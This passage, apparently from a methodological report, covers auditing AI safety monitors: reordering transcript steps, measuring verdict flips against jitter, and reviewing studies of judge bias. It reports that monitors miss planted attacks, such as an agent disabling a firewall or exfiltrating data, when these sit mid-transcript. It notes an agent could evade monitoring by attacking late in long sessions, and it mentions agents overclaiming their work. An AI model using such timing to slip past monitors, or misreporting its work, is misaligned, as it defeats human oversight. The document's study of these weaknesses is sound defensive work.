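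Comparing many runs of the same task removes the need to infer dependencies from a single transcript. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each successful run as one possible ordering of the steps in a hidden dependency graph. In its cloud-computing example, the agent creates a network, then creates a switch and a security group in either order, and finally starts the servers. If two steps appear in both orders across runs, they are probably independent. The method allows for occasional errors in the log, so a single reversed pair doesn't remove a dependency from the graph.

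The method works well only if the runs vary enough. On six cloud tasks, the inferred dependency arrows scored 0.41 when the runs showed 80% of the independent pairs of steps in both orders, and 0.87 when they showed 90%. A score of 1 means no missing or extra arrows. On a 41-step genetics workflow, the method found 44 of the 48 true arrows and added 20 false ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues prefer extra arrows to missing ones, because a missing dependency can crash a run while an extra one only slows it down.

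However, successful runs reveal only the ordering that the task needs to work. A bank transfer goes through whether or not the user approved it first. If the agent paid first in some successful runs and asked first in others, the method could treat approval and payment as independent, so the auditor still has to add the arrows that the policy requires by hand.

Zhao used automatically recovered graphs to predict which runs would fail, then rewired the arrows so that each step kept the same number of predecessors but depended on different ones. Across six data sets, the original graphs predicted failure no better than the rewired ones, so the predictions provide no evidence that the arrows pointed to the right steps. The result doesn't show that the arrows were wrong either, because two of the four measurements taken from each graph could not change under the rewiring.

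### When a single agent has read everything

A language-model agent usually writes each step with all the earlier steps in its context. *CausalFlow* (2026), which looks for the steps that cause failures, therefore models a run as a chain in which every step depends on all the preceding ones. If one step changes, the later steps have to run again. On this view, the payment transcript has only one admissible order, so no reordering test is possible.

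Whether that view is too strict depends on what the monitor judges. Suppose the office agent also reads an email warning that criminals have taken over the rental firm's bank account. The payment call uses nothing from the email, so steps 2 and 3 of the procedure give no arrow from the email to the payment. But the agent knew of the risk when it paid only if it had already read the email. A monitor that checks only for the user's approval should return the same verdict on both orders, but one that looks for recklessness should return different verdicts, so its policy requires that arrow.

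A more practical problem is that reordering steps can make the agent's reasoning text false. If the auditor moves the price look-up to just after the approval, the transcript may show the agent writing "the price list confirms €80" before it has opened the list. The monitor could fairly treat that sentence as a fabrication, and its verdict would then change because the edit introduced a false statement.

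One remedy is to remove the reasoning from both versions, though the result then applies only to monitors that don't see reasoning. Another is to rewrite the reasoning so that every sentence is true in both orders, and use the same text in each version. Re-running the agent would also give coherent text, but the agent might act differently, and the auditor would be comparing two different runs.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that patched-together reasoning affects language models. They merged rounds of their training transcripts, which left several unrelated trains of thought in one block. Agents trained on the most heavily merged transcripts hit the 128-round limit two to three times as often as agents trained on more cautiously merged ones. Rewriting each block as a single coherent passage removed most of the difference. These were agents in training rather than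 monitors, but it would be unwise for an auditor to assume that such text has no effect on monitors.

### Parallel calls and sub-agents

The objection about what the agent knew mostly doesn't apply to steps that run at the same time. An agent that starts the calendar and price look-ups together has seen neither result when it makes the two calls. Swapping the calls doesn't change what the agent knew when it chose them, so there is little reason for a monitor's verdict to change. Steps like these are the best place to begin testing, even though they give only two orders of the payment transcript.

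Sub-agents, which are agents that a main agent starts to do part of the work, allow many more possible orderings. Each sub-agent is a process in Lamport's sense. Its own steps stay in order, its first step comes after the main agent's instruction, and the main agent uses its report only after receiving it. Between those points, steps from different sub-agents can interleave in any way. Three steps from one sub-agent and two from another can interleave in 10 ways, and five steps from each can interleave in 252.

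However, two sub-agents that run in parallel aren't necessarily independent. If both write to the same file, the second write may erase the first. The auditor then needs an arrow between the two writes, but may not know which way it should point.

### When the log has the order wrong

A log can record when the agent requested an action, when the action took effect or when the result came back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a "commitment gap" in which an action has taken effect outside the system but the software never saves the result. A payment can therefore be missing from a transcript even though the money has left the account. Delays between these events can also make the verdict depend on which one is logged. Suppose a policy requires approval before payment, and the agent requests the payment at 10:01, the user approves it at 10:02 and the bank sends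 the money at 10:03. The payment looks compliant in a log of bank events but looks like a violation in a log of requests. The policy needs to specify which of these events must come after approval.

Shared state outside the log causes a similar problem. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. In an office, the missing event might be a manager's spoken approval, or edits that two sub-agents made to a shared document without mentioning them in their messages.

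Lamport proposes two remedies. Users can pass the missing information to the system, for example by giving the second request a later timestamp than the first, or the system can use physical clocks that agree closely enough to put the events in the right order. Agent software can record when each call started and finished, which sub-agent made it, and which files or accounts it read or changed. The order of two calls is certain if one finished before the other began and their clocks agree, but not if the calls overlapped.

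Being unsure whether two steps depend on each other is a reason to draw an arrow between them. If they clearly depend on each other but the log doesn't show which came first, swapping them belongs under "no expectation". When those two steps are the approval and the payment, the problem goes beyond the invariance test, because nobody can tell from the transcript whether the agent broke the rule.

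## Measuring how often the verdict changes

Once the auditor has a list of changes and knows which orders are admissible, the next job is to run the monitor on both versions of each transcript and count the flips. A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of the same case. Some flips would have happened anyway, because a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, so the auditor has to measure that too:

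1. Fix the monitor's model version, policy, surrounding prompt, output format and temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words).
2. Judge each original transcript at least three times. The jitter is the share of pairs of runs that disagree.
3. Judge the changed transcripts in the same period, since providers sometimes update a model without renaming it.
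4. Work out the flip rate for each kind of change and subtract the jitter. The result is the excess flip rate.
5. Resample whole cases to get an interval around the excess.
6. Repeat the calculation separately for clear cases and for cases where people disagree about the right verdict.

Comparing accuracy before and after the change would be quicker, but it can miss changed verdicts because the monitor may make the same number of mistakes on different cases. If accuracy is 90% both times, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0%, if the monitor repeats the same mistakes, to 20%, if it makes entirely different ones.

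### How often monitors disagree with themselves

Setting the temperature to zero reduces random changes in the verdict but doesn't eliminate them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on repeated questions from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. That test used just 29 questions. In earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against changing the temperature just to make results less noisy. An auditor should use the same temperature as the live monitor.

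In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with fixed model versions and temperature 0. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, not agent transcripts. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many close calls a test set contains, so an auditor can't rely on a figure from another set. Ayyagari suspects, but did not test, that the cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider's computers are handling at the same time.

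For agent transcripts, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a useful measurement. Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 runs in which an agent had not covered every file, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. It judged each run eight times. The results can be expressed in at least three ways:

- In 8.9% of runs, at least one of the eight verdicts differed from the others.
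- A single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time.
- Two verdicts picked at random would have differed roughly 3% to 4% of the time.

The last figure follows from the other two. It is the one to subtract when a flip is defined as a difference between a single verdict on the original and a single verdict on the changed version.

The changed version has jitter of its own. Suppose the monitor calls a transcript unsafe with probability p in the original order and q in the new one. The chance of a flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while the jitter is 2p(1 − p) on the original and 2q(1 − q) on the changed version. Subtracting the average of the two jitters from the flip rate leaves exactly

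(p − q)².

This difference is zero if the change has no effect and positive otherwise. If the auditor subtracts only the original's jitter, the result can be negative when the change happens to make the monitor more consistent, so it is worth rerunning the changed transcripts too.

Because the excess flip rate is the square of the change in the rate of unsafe verdicts, it can also make a large effect look small. If a borderline transcript gets an unsafe verdict in 40% of runs before a change and 60% after it, the excess flip rate is only 4 percentage points, although the rate of unsafe verdicts has risen by 20. The auditor should therefore record how many verdicts flip in each direction.

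### A worked example

An auditor judges 200 transcripts, judges them all again unchanged, and then judges a reordered version of each. The second run's verdicts differ from the first run's in 10 cases, so the jitter is 5%. The verdicts on the reordered versions differ from the first run's in 18 cases, or 9%, so the excess flip rate is 4 percentage points.

If these percentages came from two independent samples of 200, the 95% margin of error would be

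1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.050,

or about 5 points. The excess could then plausibly lie anywhere between −1 and 9 points, so the auditor could neither establish an effect nor rule out a large one. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample, getting it down to 2 points would take about 1,240 cases.

In fact both percentages come from the same 200 transcripts, and the calculation can use that. For each case, write 1 if the verdict flipped and 0 if it didn't, then subtract 1 if it jittered. A case that did both scores zero and adds no noise to the result. The margin therefore depends on how many of the 10 jittery cases also flipped:

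| Cases that both jittered and flipped | 95% margin with 200 cases | Cases needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 points | about 1,330 |
| 5 | 4.1 points | about 850 |
| 10 | 2.7 points | about 370 |

If the reordering has no effect, the expected overlap is five, because when the first two verdicts on a transcript differ, a third must match one of them and is equally likely to match either. With that overlap, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.1 points, which just includes zero. Pairing helps, but this auditor needs more transcripts. Extra reruns would make the jitter estimate steadier but wouldn't add new cases.

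Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of *detecting* an effect. With 5% jitter, it gives 185 cases for an excess of 5 points, 477 for 3 points, and about 280 for the 4 points in this example. However, the formula assumes the jitter is known exactly. The standard formula for comparing two independent percentages allows for uncertainty in both, and gives about 640 cases for the same 4 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, offers a formula of this second kind and can also simulate cases whose results are linked.

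#### Several versions of the same transcript

If the auditor tries five reorderings of each of the 200 transcripts, the 1,000 comparisons may not be independent, because a verdict that changes under one reordering may well change under the others. In the extreme case, where either all five reorderings of a transcript change the verdict or none do, treating the comparisons as independent would make the margin of error too narrow by a factor of 2.2.

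The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole cases. A program draws 200 cases at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and includes every version and rerun of each case it draws. It then computes the excess flip rate. It repeats both steps thousands of times (10,000 in Weng and colleagues' study) and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If several transcripts come from one scenario, the program should draw whole scenarios rather than individual cases.

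Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, follows the same principle when testing whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Each question has six paraphrases, and Kaplan resamples the questions rather than the paraphrases. Kaplan cites a study by Messing in which the usual methods gave standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Two more of Kaplan's practices suit an audit of monitors. One is the null test, which runs the full procedure on two samples from an unchanged system to check that the difference is near zero. The other is to state how large an effect the audit could have missed. The auditor in the example, using the margin for independent samples, should report that an excess of up to 9 points remains possible, rather than that "reordering had no significant effect". Even a well-measured excess of zero isn't sufficient,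 because a monitor that always answers "safe" would also have one. The audit therefore also needs a later test of paired discrimination.

### Scores and unreadable outputs

For a monitor that returns a suspicion score, the auditor can replace the flip rate with the average absolute change in score, minus the average absolute change between identical runs. If reordering raises one transcript's score by 2 and lowers another's by 2, the mean score stays the same, but the average absolute change is 2. Counting how many transcripts cross the alarm threshold is also useful, because the threshold determines whether anyone reads them.

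A stable average is weak evidence that individual scores are stable. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public administration, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but averaging over so many items hides most changes in individual scores.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each mark 15 items from Thai bar exams three times at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, self-agreement was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The sample is small, and even with high agreement on this scale, scores near an alarm threshold could still cross it between runs.

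Sometimes the software can't find a verdict in a monitor's reply. When Ayyagari asked for verdicts in ordinary text, this happened with about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, so the main experiment forced every judge to use a fixed format. Weng and colleagues did not enforce a format because support for this varies between providers. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted the setting but still returned ordinary prose.

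The choice had a large effect on their results for that model. They dropped 55 of its 300 transcripts because they could not compute the jitter. The other 245 were each judged under three rewrites meant to keep the policy's meaning. Of the 735 verdicts this should have produced, 153 were unreadable. The excess flip rate is 7.6% if those are left out and 26.6% if each is counted as a flip. Counting the 55 dropped transcripts as flips too would raise it to about 40%.

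The auditor should handle unreadable replies by the same rule as the live system, including any retries. An unreadable reply counts as an alarm if the software sends the transcript to a human reviewer, and as a "safe" verdict if it lets the agent carry on. The auditor should also report the number of unreadable replies alongside the excess flip rate.

### A full measurement, on the policy side

The most detailed study to use this procedure is the one by Weng and colleagues. Because it rewrites the policy and not the transcript, its numbers can't tell an auditor how monitors react to reordered steps or renamed files, but its design carries over. The base policy has six rules, covering matters such as fraud, sharing a user's data without authorisation and taking consequential actions that the user did not verify. A language model rewrote it in five main ways:

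| Rewrite | What changes | Meant to keep the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Active sentences become passive, or clauses move | Yes |
| Synonyms | "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | Yes |
| Exceptions moved | Exceptions go into a section at the front | Yes |
| Weaker obligation | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | No |
| Safe-first framing | Safe conduct comes before unsafe conduct | No |

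Three annotators checked the rewrites on six points: how strongly the policy obliges the agent, which conduct it covers, what the exceptions are, who has to justify an action, which verdict applies when there is doubt, and how serious a risk must be to count. A meaning-preserving rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

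Even this strict check leaves some doubt. In the paper's example of synonyms, "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent". A manager can authorise the release of someone's data without that person's consent, so different verdicts for the two phrases might be justified.

The 500 transcripts came from two public collections with human safety labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all of them, and the other monitors judged samples of 200 to 300. Each monitor ran at temperature 0 and judged each of its transcripts eight times, three times under the original policy and once under each rewrite. Half of the transcripts were shorter than about 470 words, which is short compared with many real agent runs.

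The table gives the excess flip rate for each rewrite. The last column instead gives the plain flip rate when a lenient policy covering the same risks replaced a strict one, so the verdicts should change.

| Monitor | Jitter | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Those three pooled | Weaker obligation | Safe-first framing | Strict to lenient (plain flip rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
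| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | −2.5% | 3.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini's results show why the subtraction matters. Its plain flip rates of 7% to 9% are almost as high as Gemini 3 Flash's, but most of those flips are jitter, and its pooled excess is only 1.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's pooled excess is slightly below zero.

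Weng and colleagues report in their abstract that the largest effect of a meaning-preserving rewrite is 9.1%. That is the largest effect of moving the exceptions, but changing the sentence structure had a larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4%. Neither number is precise, and the 95% interval for the 9.1% runs from 3.2% to 14.6%.

In one example, an agent had republished material from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict in all three runs under the original policy. After the synonym rewrite, it answered "unsafe" and cited the site's copyright notice.

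#### How firm the figures are

The study probably subtracts too much jitter. Weng and colleagues use the majority of three runs as the original verdict, but they measure jitter between pairs of single runs. A majority varies less than a single run, so a rewrite with no effect would produce fewer flips than the measured jitter, possibly only about half as many. This may help explain an odd result for GPT-5.4-mini on the R-Judge transcripts, where the excess was −2.9% and the whole interval was below zero. Weng and colleagues attribute it to higher jitter on short, formulaic transcripts, but a correct subtraction should already account for that.

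If the right baseline were half the jitter, the pooled excess would be about 4.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are upper limits, but they make the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol has no excess less certain.

The results also changed over time and between policies. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment later, Gemini 3 Flash's jitter had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, and its excess for sentence structure had dropped from 10.4% to 2.1%. They suspect that providers had updated the models. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest pooled excess of the four smaller monitors to the largest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest, at 0.5%. A result for one policy and month therefore does not reliably predict the result for another. Increasing the reruns from three to six had much less effect, changing the pooled excess by at most 0.8 points.

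#### Clear and disputed cases

A flip is harder to excuse when people agree about the case. Each ASSEBench transcript has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the labels match. Under the meaning-preserving rewrites, the excess on clear cases was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On disputed cases, where the labels differ, it was 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.3%. The excess appears on clear cases too, so disputed cases don't explain the effect.

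Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of each smaller monitor's flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases under meaning-preserving rewrites. This share is much harder to interpret because it includes jitter. It was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that model showed no excess. Two-thirds of the labelled cases in its sample were clear, and three of the five rewrites preserved the meaning, so about 40% of randomly scattered flips would be "unreasonable". The share still counts against a monitor in the composite score on the study's summary sheet, called a Judge Card. The excess flip rate on clear cases is a better measure.

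#### Do monitors react equally to both kinds of change?

Weng and colleagues' biggest test doesn't support their conclusion that monitors respond to meaningful and meaningless changes in a policy with "comparable strength". Even for Gemini 3 Flash, where the gap is smallest, switching from the strict to the lenient policy had more than four times the effect of the meaning-preserving rewrites. Across the five monitors, 515 of the 516 flips in that test went in the expected direction.

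That comparison is lopsided, however, because the two policies differ a great deal. The strict one tells the monitor to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one tells it to lean towards "safe". Comparing small edits with small edits is fairer, and their effects are comparable in strength. Weakening the obligation and changing the framing gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an excess of 4.9% and 6.8%, against 3.6% for the meaning-preserving rewrites. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 6.1% and 9.7%, against 7.6%.

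Similar flip rates suggest that, for some monitors, a harmless rewording can change the verdict about as often as a slight change to the rules. They don't prove that a monitor can't tell the edits apart. A slight softening of the rules should change only a few verdicts, and the annotators found that 30% of the edits meant to alter the meaning had left it intact.

### Does crude scoring exaggerate the problem?

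In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have overstated how sensitive language models are to wording. They tested seven models on questions from six test sets, with 12 wordings of the instructions, and marked the answers in two ways. The crude method used fixed rules, such as matching the text of an answer or comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The other asked a second language model whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

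When fixed rules were used to mark the answers, the model Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The standard deviation across wordings was 0.28, but fell to 0.005 when a language model marked the answers instead. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the rules failing to recognise correct answers in an unexpected form.

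Weng and colleagues accept this warning and try to address it in their design. They count only certified rewrites as harmless, subtract jitter, and ask monitors for a safe/unsafe verdict that needs no interpretation. The other three smaller monitors returned a readable verdict every time, so crude scoring can't explain their flips. It could still affect the result for Gemini 3 Flash, whose excess more than triples if unreadable replies count as flips.

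Hua and colleagues' remedy is also less helpful for monitors. A language model can mark another model's answers if its own judgement is reliable, but an audit of a monitor tests whether the monitor's judgement is reliable.

Their stable averages also hide changes to individual questions. When people marked the answers to 50 questions from each test set, all 12 wordings gave the same result, right or wrong, for 73% of the questions. The figure ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. At least one wording changed the result for the other 27%, but that number isn't comparable with a flip rate between two versions, because each question was asked in 12 wordings and some of the changes may be jitter. Likewise, as an auditor tries more orders of each transcript, the share of transcripts that ever flip will grow, even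 if the average flip rate between two orders stays the same.

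## What tests show about order, names and authorship

Weng and colleagues measured how monitors react to a reworded policy. Far fewer experiments have changed the transcript instead. Many of the results on order and names come from tests of systems other than monitors, such as models answering exam questions, judges choosing between two chatbot replies, or the agents themselves. An auditor can still learn from these results, but has to keep track of what each experiment changed.

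### Swapping answers and swapping steps

Most research on order concerns lists of alternatives. A researcher shows a judge two answers to the same question, labelled A and B, and asks which is better, then swaps the answers under those labels and asks again. Neither answer depends on the other, so the swap doesn't change what either one means. A judge that chose A the first time should choose B the second time, because its preferred answer is now labelled B.

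The steps of a transcript aren't alternatives. One swap is harmless and another turns a safe run into a violation, and the monitor judges the steps together rather than picking a winner. So a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first has no exact counterpart in a monitor that reads one transcript. It might turn into a habit of giving early steps too much weight, but only a test on transcripts could confirm that. (A monitor does face a list of alternatives in its scoring scale, where the order of the scores can also bias it.)

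*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports the broadest recent measurement of this kind. The researchers used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and put the correct answer in place A for every question, then in B, C and D. They then subtracted each model's lowest accuracy across the four places from its highest. The table gives this gap in percentage points for four of their eight models, all with extended thinking switched off.

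| Model | Answers directly | Answers directly, after five examples | Reasons first | Reasons first, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Each gap is a lower bound on the share of answers that changed. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points between A and B, so it must have gone from right to wrong on at least 56.9% of the questions.

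Larger models and written-out reasoning usually narrowed the gap, and DeepSeek-V3.2 performed almost evenly in its thinking mode. But GPT-5.2's widest gap in English came when it reasoned first and had examples to follow. Without examples, its gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English, while Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic and 2.9 in English. A company whose agents work in several languages can't assume that English test results hold for the others.

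A second experiment comes closer to a monitor's job. The researchers gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions, from first to last. Accuracy was usually highest when the document was near the beginning or the end. Averaged over four languages, the accuracy gap between positions was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

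Chance alone could produce a gap as small as GPT-5.2's, because the highest of five noisy figures always exceeds the lowest. Each position had 500 questions per language. If a tenth of the results changed at random between any two positions, the expected gap would be about 2.3 points even without position bias.

### Judges that compare two answers

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited judges across model versions in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They swapped the two candidate answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its preference in 32.0% of cases. Four releases of the MiniMax model changed theirs in 11.7% to 14.7% of cases, and the newest, M2.7, had the highest rate. A newer release of a monitor's model may therefore be no less sensitive to order than the last one.

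The audit doesn't subtract jitter, but another of its experiments allows a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on each comparison and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. If p is the judge's accuracy and ρ the correlation, two runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

For the Qwen judges, ρ was at least 0.944. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, so its jitter was at most about 3%, and nearly all of its 32% flip rate must come from swapping the answers. For the MiniMax judges, ρ was only 0.66 to 0.71. A judge with that correlation and an accuracy of, say, 85% would have a jitter of 7% to 9%, which is more than half of the MiniMax flip rates. This estimate is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues took the repeated samples at a temperature of 0.7 and ran their main tests at 0.1. Even so, the raw flip rates may overstate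 how much the order of the answers affects the MiniMax judges.

The more accurate of the eight judges tended to flip less often (correlation −0.957). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a judge that picks a different answer after the swap must be wrong in one of the two orders.

*BabelJudge* also swaps the order of two answers, one good and one deliberately spoiled. Its only judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that runs on a laptop. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders in 67% of cases in Hindi, 64% in Arabic, 63% in English and 48% in Swahili. According to the paper, the Swahili verdicts depended more on which answer came first than on which was better.

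The paper's other figures don't support that reading well. In Swahili, the good answer won only 8 percentage points more often in one slot than in the other. The judge picked the good answer 66% of the time overall, so two unrelated verdicts on the same pair would agree about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). They would agree somewhat less often if the judge sometimes declared a tie. Random variation could therefore explain most of the disagreement. The experiment didn't include identical reruns, which would have shown whether it does.

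The differences between languages are also uncertain. Each language had 100 pairs, all made from the same ten reference answers. Even 100 independent pairs would leave a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, and the shared references widen it.

*BabelJudge* also defines nine changes to agent transcripts but gives no results for them. None of the nine is a harmless reordering or relabelling. For instance, one replaces a tool's name with that of the wrong tool, so the judge should prefer the original.

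### Where the fault lies in a long transcript

Some experiments do change what surrounds a fault within a transcript. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested monitors on the records of coding agents, which often run past 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They took transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall and added 800,000 tokens of innocent activity to the beginning. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

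That edit changes both the length of the transcript and the position of the fault. In another experiment, Martin and Roger added an obvious attack, such as sending the user's data to an outside address, to one of the agent's commands and varied its position in the long transcript. The attack was hardest for monitors to catch in the middle. The effect was stronger for a model that didn't use extended thinking.

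This may be the closest thing so far to an invariance test on transcript order. The added command is harmful wherever it appears, so the correct verdict is the same for every position. The monitors could also recognise these attacks, because they caught them when Martin and Roger cut the transcript off just after the malicious command. However, the results are detection rates for each position rather than a record of which individual verdicts changed. They also come from very long transcripts, so they don't show whether a monitor reading six or sixty steps has the same weakness.

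The placement of innocent activity can greatly affect how many attacks a monitor catches. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, the model without extended thinking caught only 5% of the attacks. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking fell much less. A reminder to look for malicious actions after every tool call helped with the obvious attacks but not with the subtler ones with 300,000 tokens on either side. An agent that wanted to evade such a monitor could wait until late in a long session to attack.

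An average over several monitors can hide this kind of failure. In the length test from *The Oversight Gap*, mean accuracy declined smoothly as transcripts got longer, but no single monitor showed that pattern. Some stayed reliable and others dropped to near chance.

A monitor can also reach the right verdict by reacting to the wrong step. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports that innocent code triggered more than three-quarters of one pattern-matching monitor's alerts, before any violation had happened. If an auditor records only "safe" or "unsafe" for the whole transcript, such an alert looks correct whatever order the steps are in.

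#### Monitors that name a step

For monitors that locate the fault in a transcript, a preference for early or late steps may come from the instructions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested a GPT-4o judge on failed airline-service runs. In 18 of the 32 runs with at least six steps, the judge chose one of the first two steps. The prompt did not state that the correct answer was the point where the agent gave up.

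The researchers then added the definition to another judge's prompt. On a scale where 0 is the start of a run and 1 is the end, the judge's average choice moved from 0.14 to 0.54 on one set of runs and from 0.28 to 0.73 on another. An auditor should therefore check the task's wording before concluding that a monitor neglects late steps.

Planted faults bring a different problem, because the editing can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* used a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step on its own. The classifier picked the altered step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. In the first system, the clues were in the agent's reasoning, and accuracy fell to 21.2% without that text.

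In a reordering test, a monitor that relies on telltale words in the planted fault would name the right step in every order without comparing steps, because the words move with the step. Consistent answers on planted faults are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can tell a payment made before approval from one made after it.

### Shuffled steps and renamed tools

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often a monitor changes its verdict when independent steps in an agent's transcript are swapped or the tools are renamed one for one. The closest experiments made these edits but tested agents or chatbots rather than monitors.

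*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports a test in which researchers kept an agent's first and last actions in place and shuffled the rest at random. They then gave the shuffled transcripts to an acting agent as examples of past work. In one shuffled transcript, the agent moves a potato to a box without first selecting it, although the original plan required that step. The acting agent did about as well with the shuffled examples as with the originals. The researchers took this as evidence that the model gained from the examples' surface form and not from their logic.

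Many of those shuffles weren't admissible, because they broke dependencies between steps. A monitor that ignored order in the same way would pass an invariance test but miss every violation that depends on the order of steps. The experiment doesn't show that monitors do ignore order, because copying the style of an example is a different task from judging whether a run broke a rule. The survey of metamorphic testing by Zheng and colleagues mentions a similar tool called Mortar, which shuffles the rounds of a conversation, but it tests chat systems rather than judges.

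*AgentLTL* gave generic arithmetic tools new names from fields such as healthcare and finance, for example `enumerate_patients`, to test whether agents had learned a procedure or only the names in it. It also restated the formal rules in the new names, so the program that checks compliance is guaranteed to give the same result. A language model that reads the renamed policy and transcript could give a different one.

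An auditor could borrow the renaming method from *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images. It replaces only the first word of each tool's name with a near-synonym, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. The new names still describe the tools, unlike random strings. A person should still check the replacements. One turns "zoom" into "widen", although zooming in narrows the view. Another turns "get" into "access", which might make a monitor for data theft more likely to flag the transcript.

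These experiments can't be used to estimate how often a monitor changes its verdict after a harmless reordering or renaming. Neither the small position gaps of large models on exam questions nor the poor results on very long transcripts show whether the rate is low or high. Even the direction of the change is unknown, since renaming a tool could make a monitor stricter or more lenient.

### Spacing, indentation and paraphrase

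Layout has had more direct tests, although mostly on essays and chatbot replies. Dev and colleagues tested the three layout changes in their Judge Reliability Harness (blank lines, spaces and indentation), along with paraphrases, on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model. They chose about ten texts from each of three test sets and measured how often each judge gave the expected label after the change.

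The paper concludes that layout changes do more damage than paraphrase on all but one test set. The table shows results averaged over the judges, and the last column gives the results from having the judges read the same text again.

| Test set | Three layout changes, averaged | Paraphrase | Identical text again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (student essays, scored 1 to 6) | 42.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
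| HarmBench (harmful replies) | 55.6% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS (national security risks) | 78.3% | 57.5% | 83.3% |

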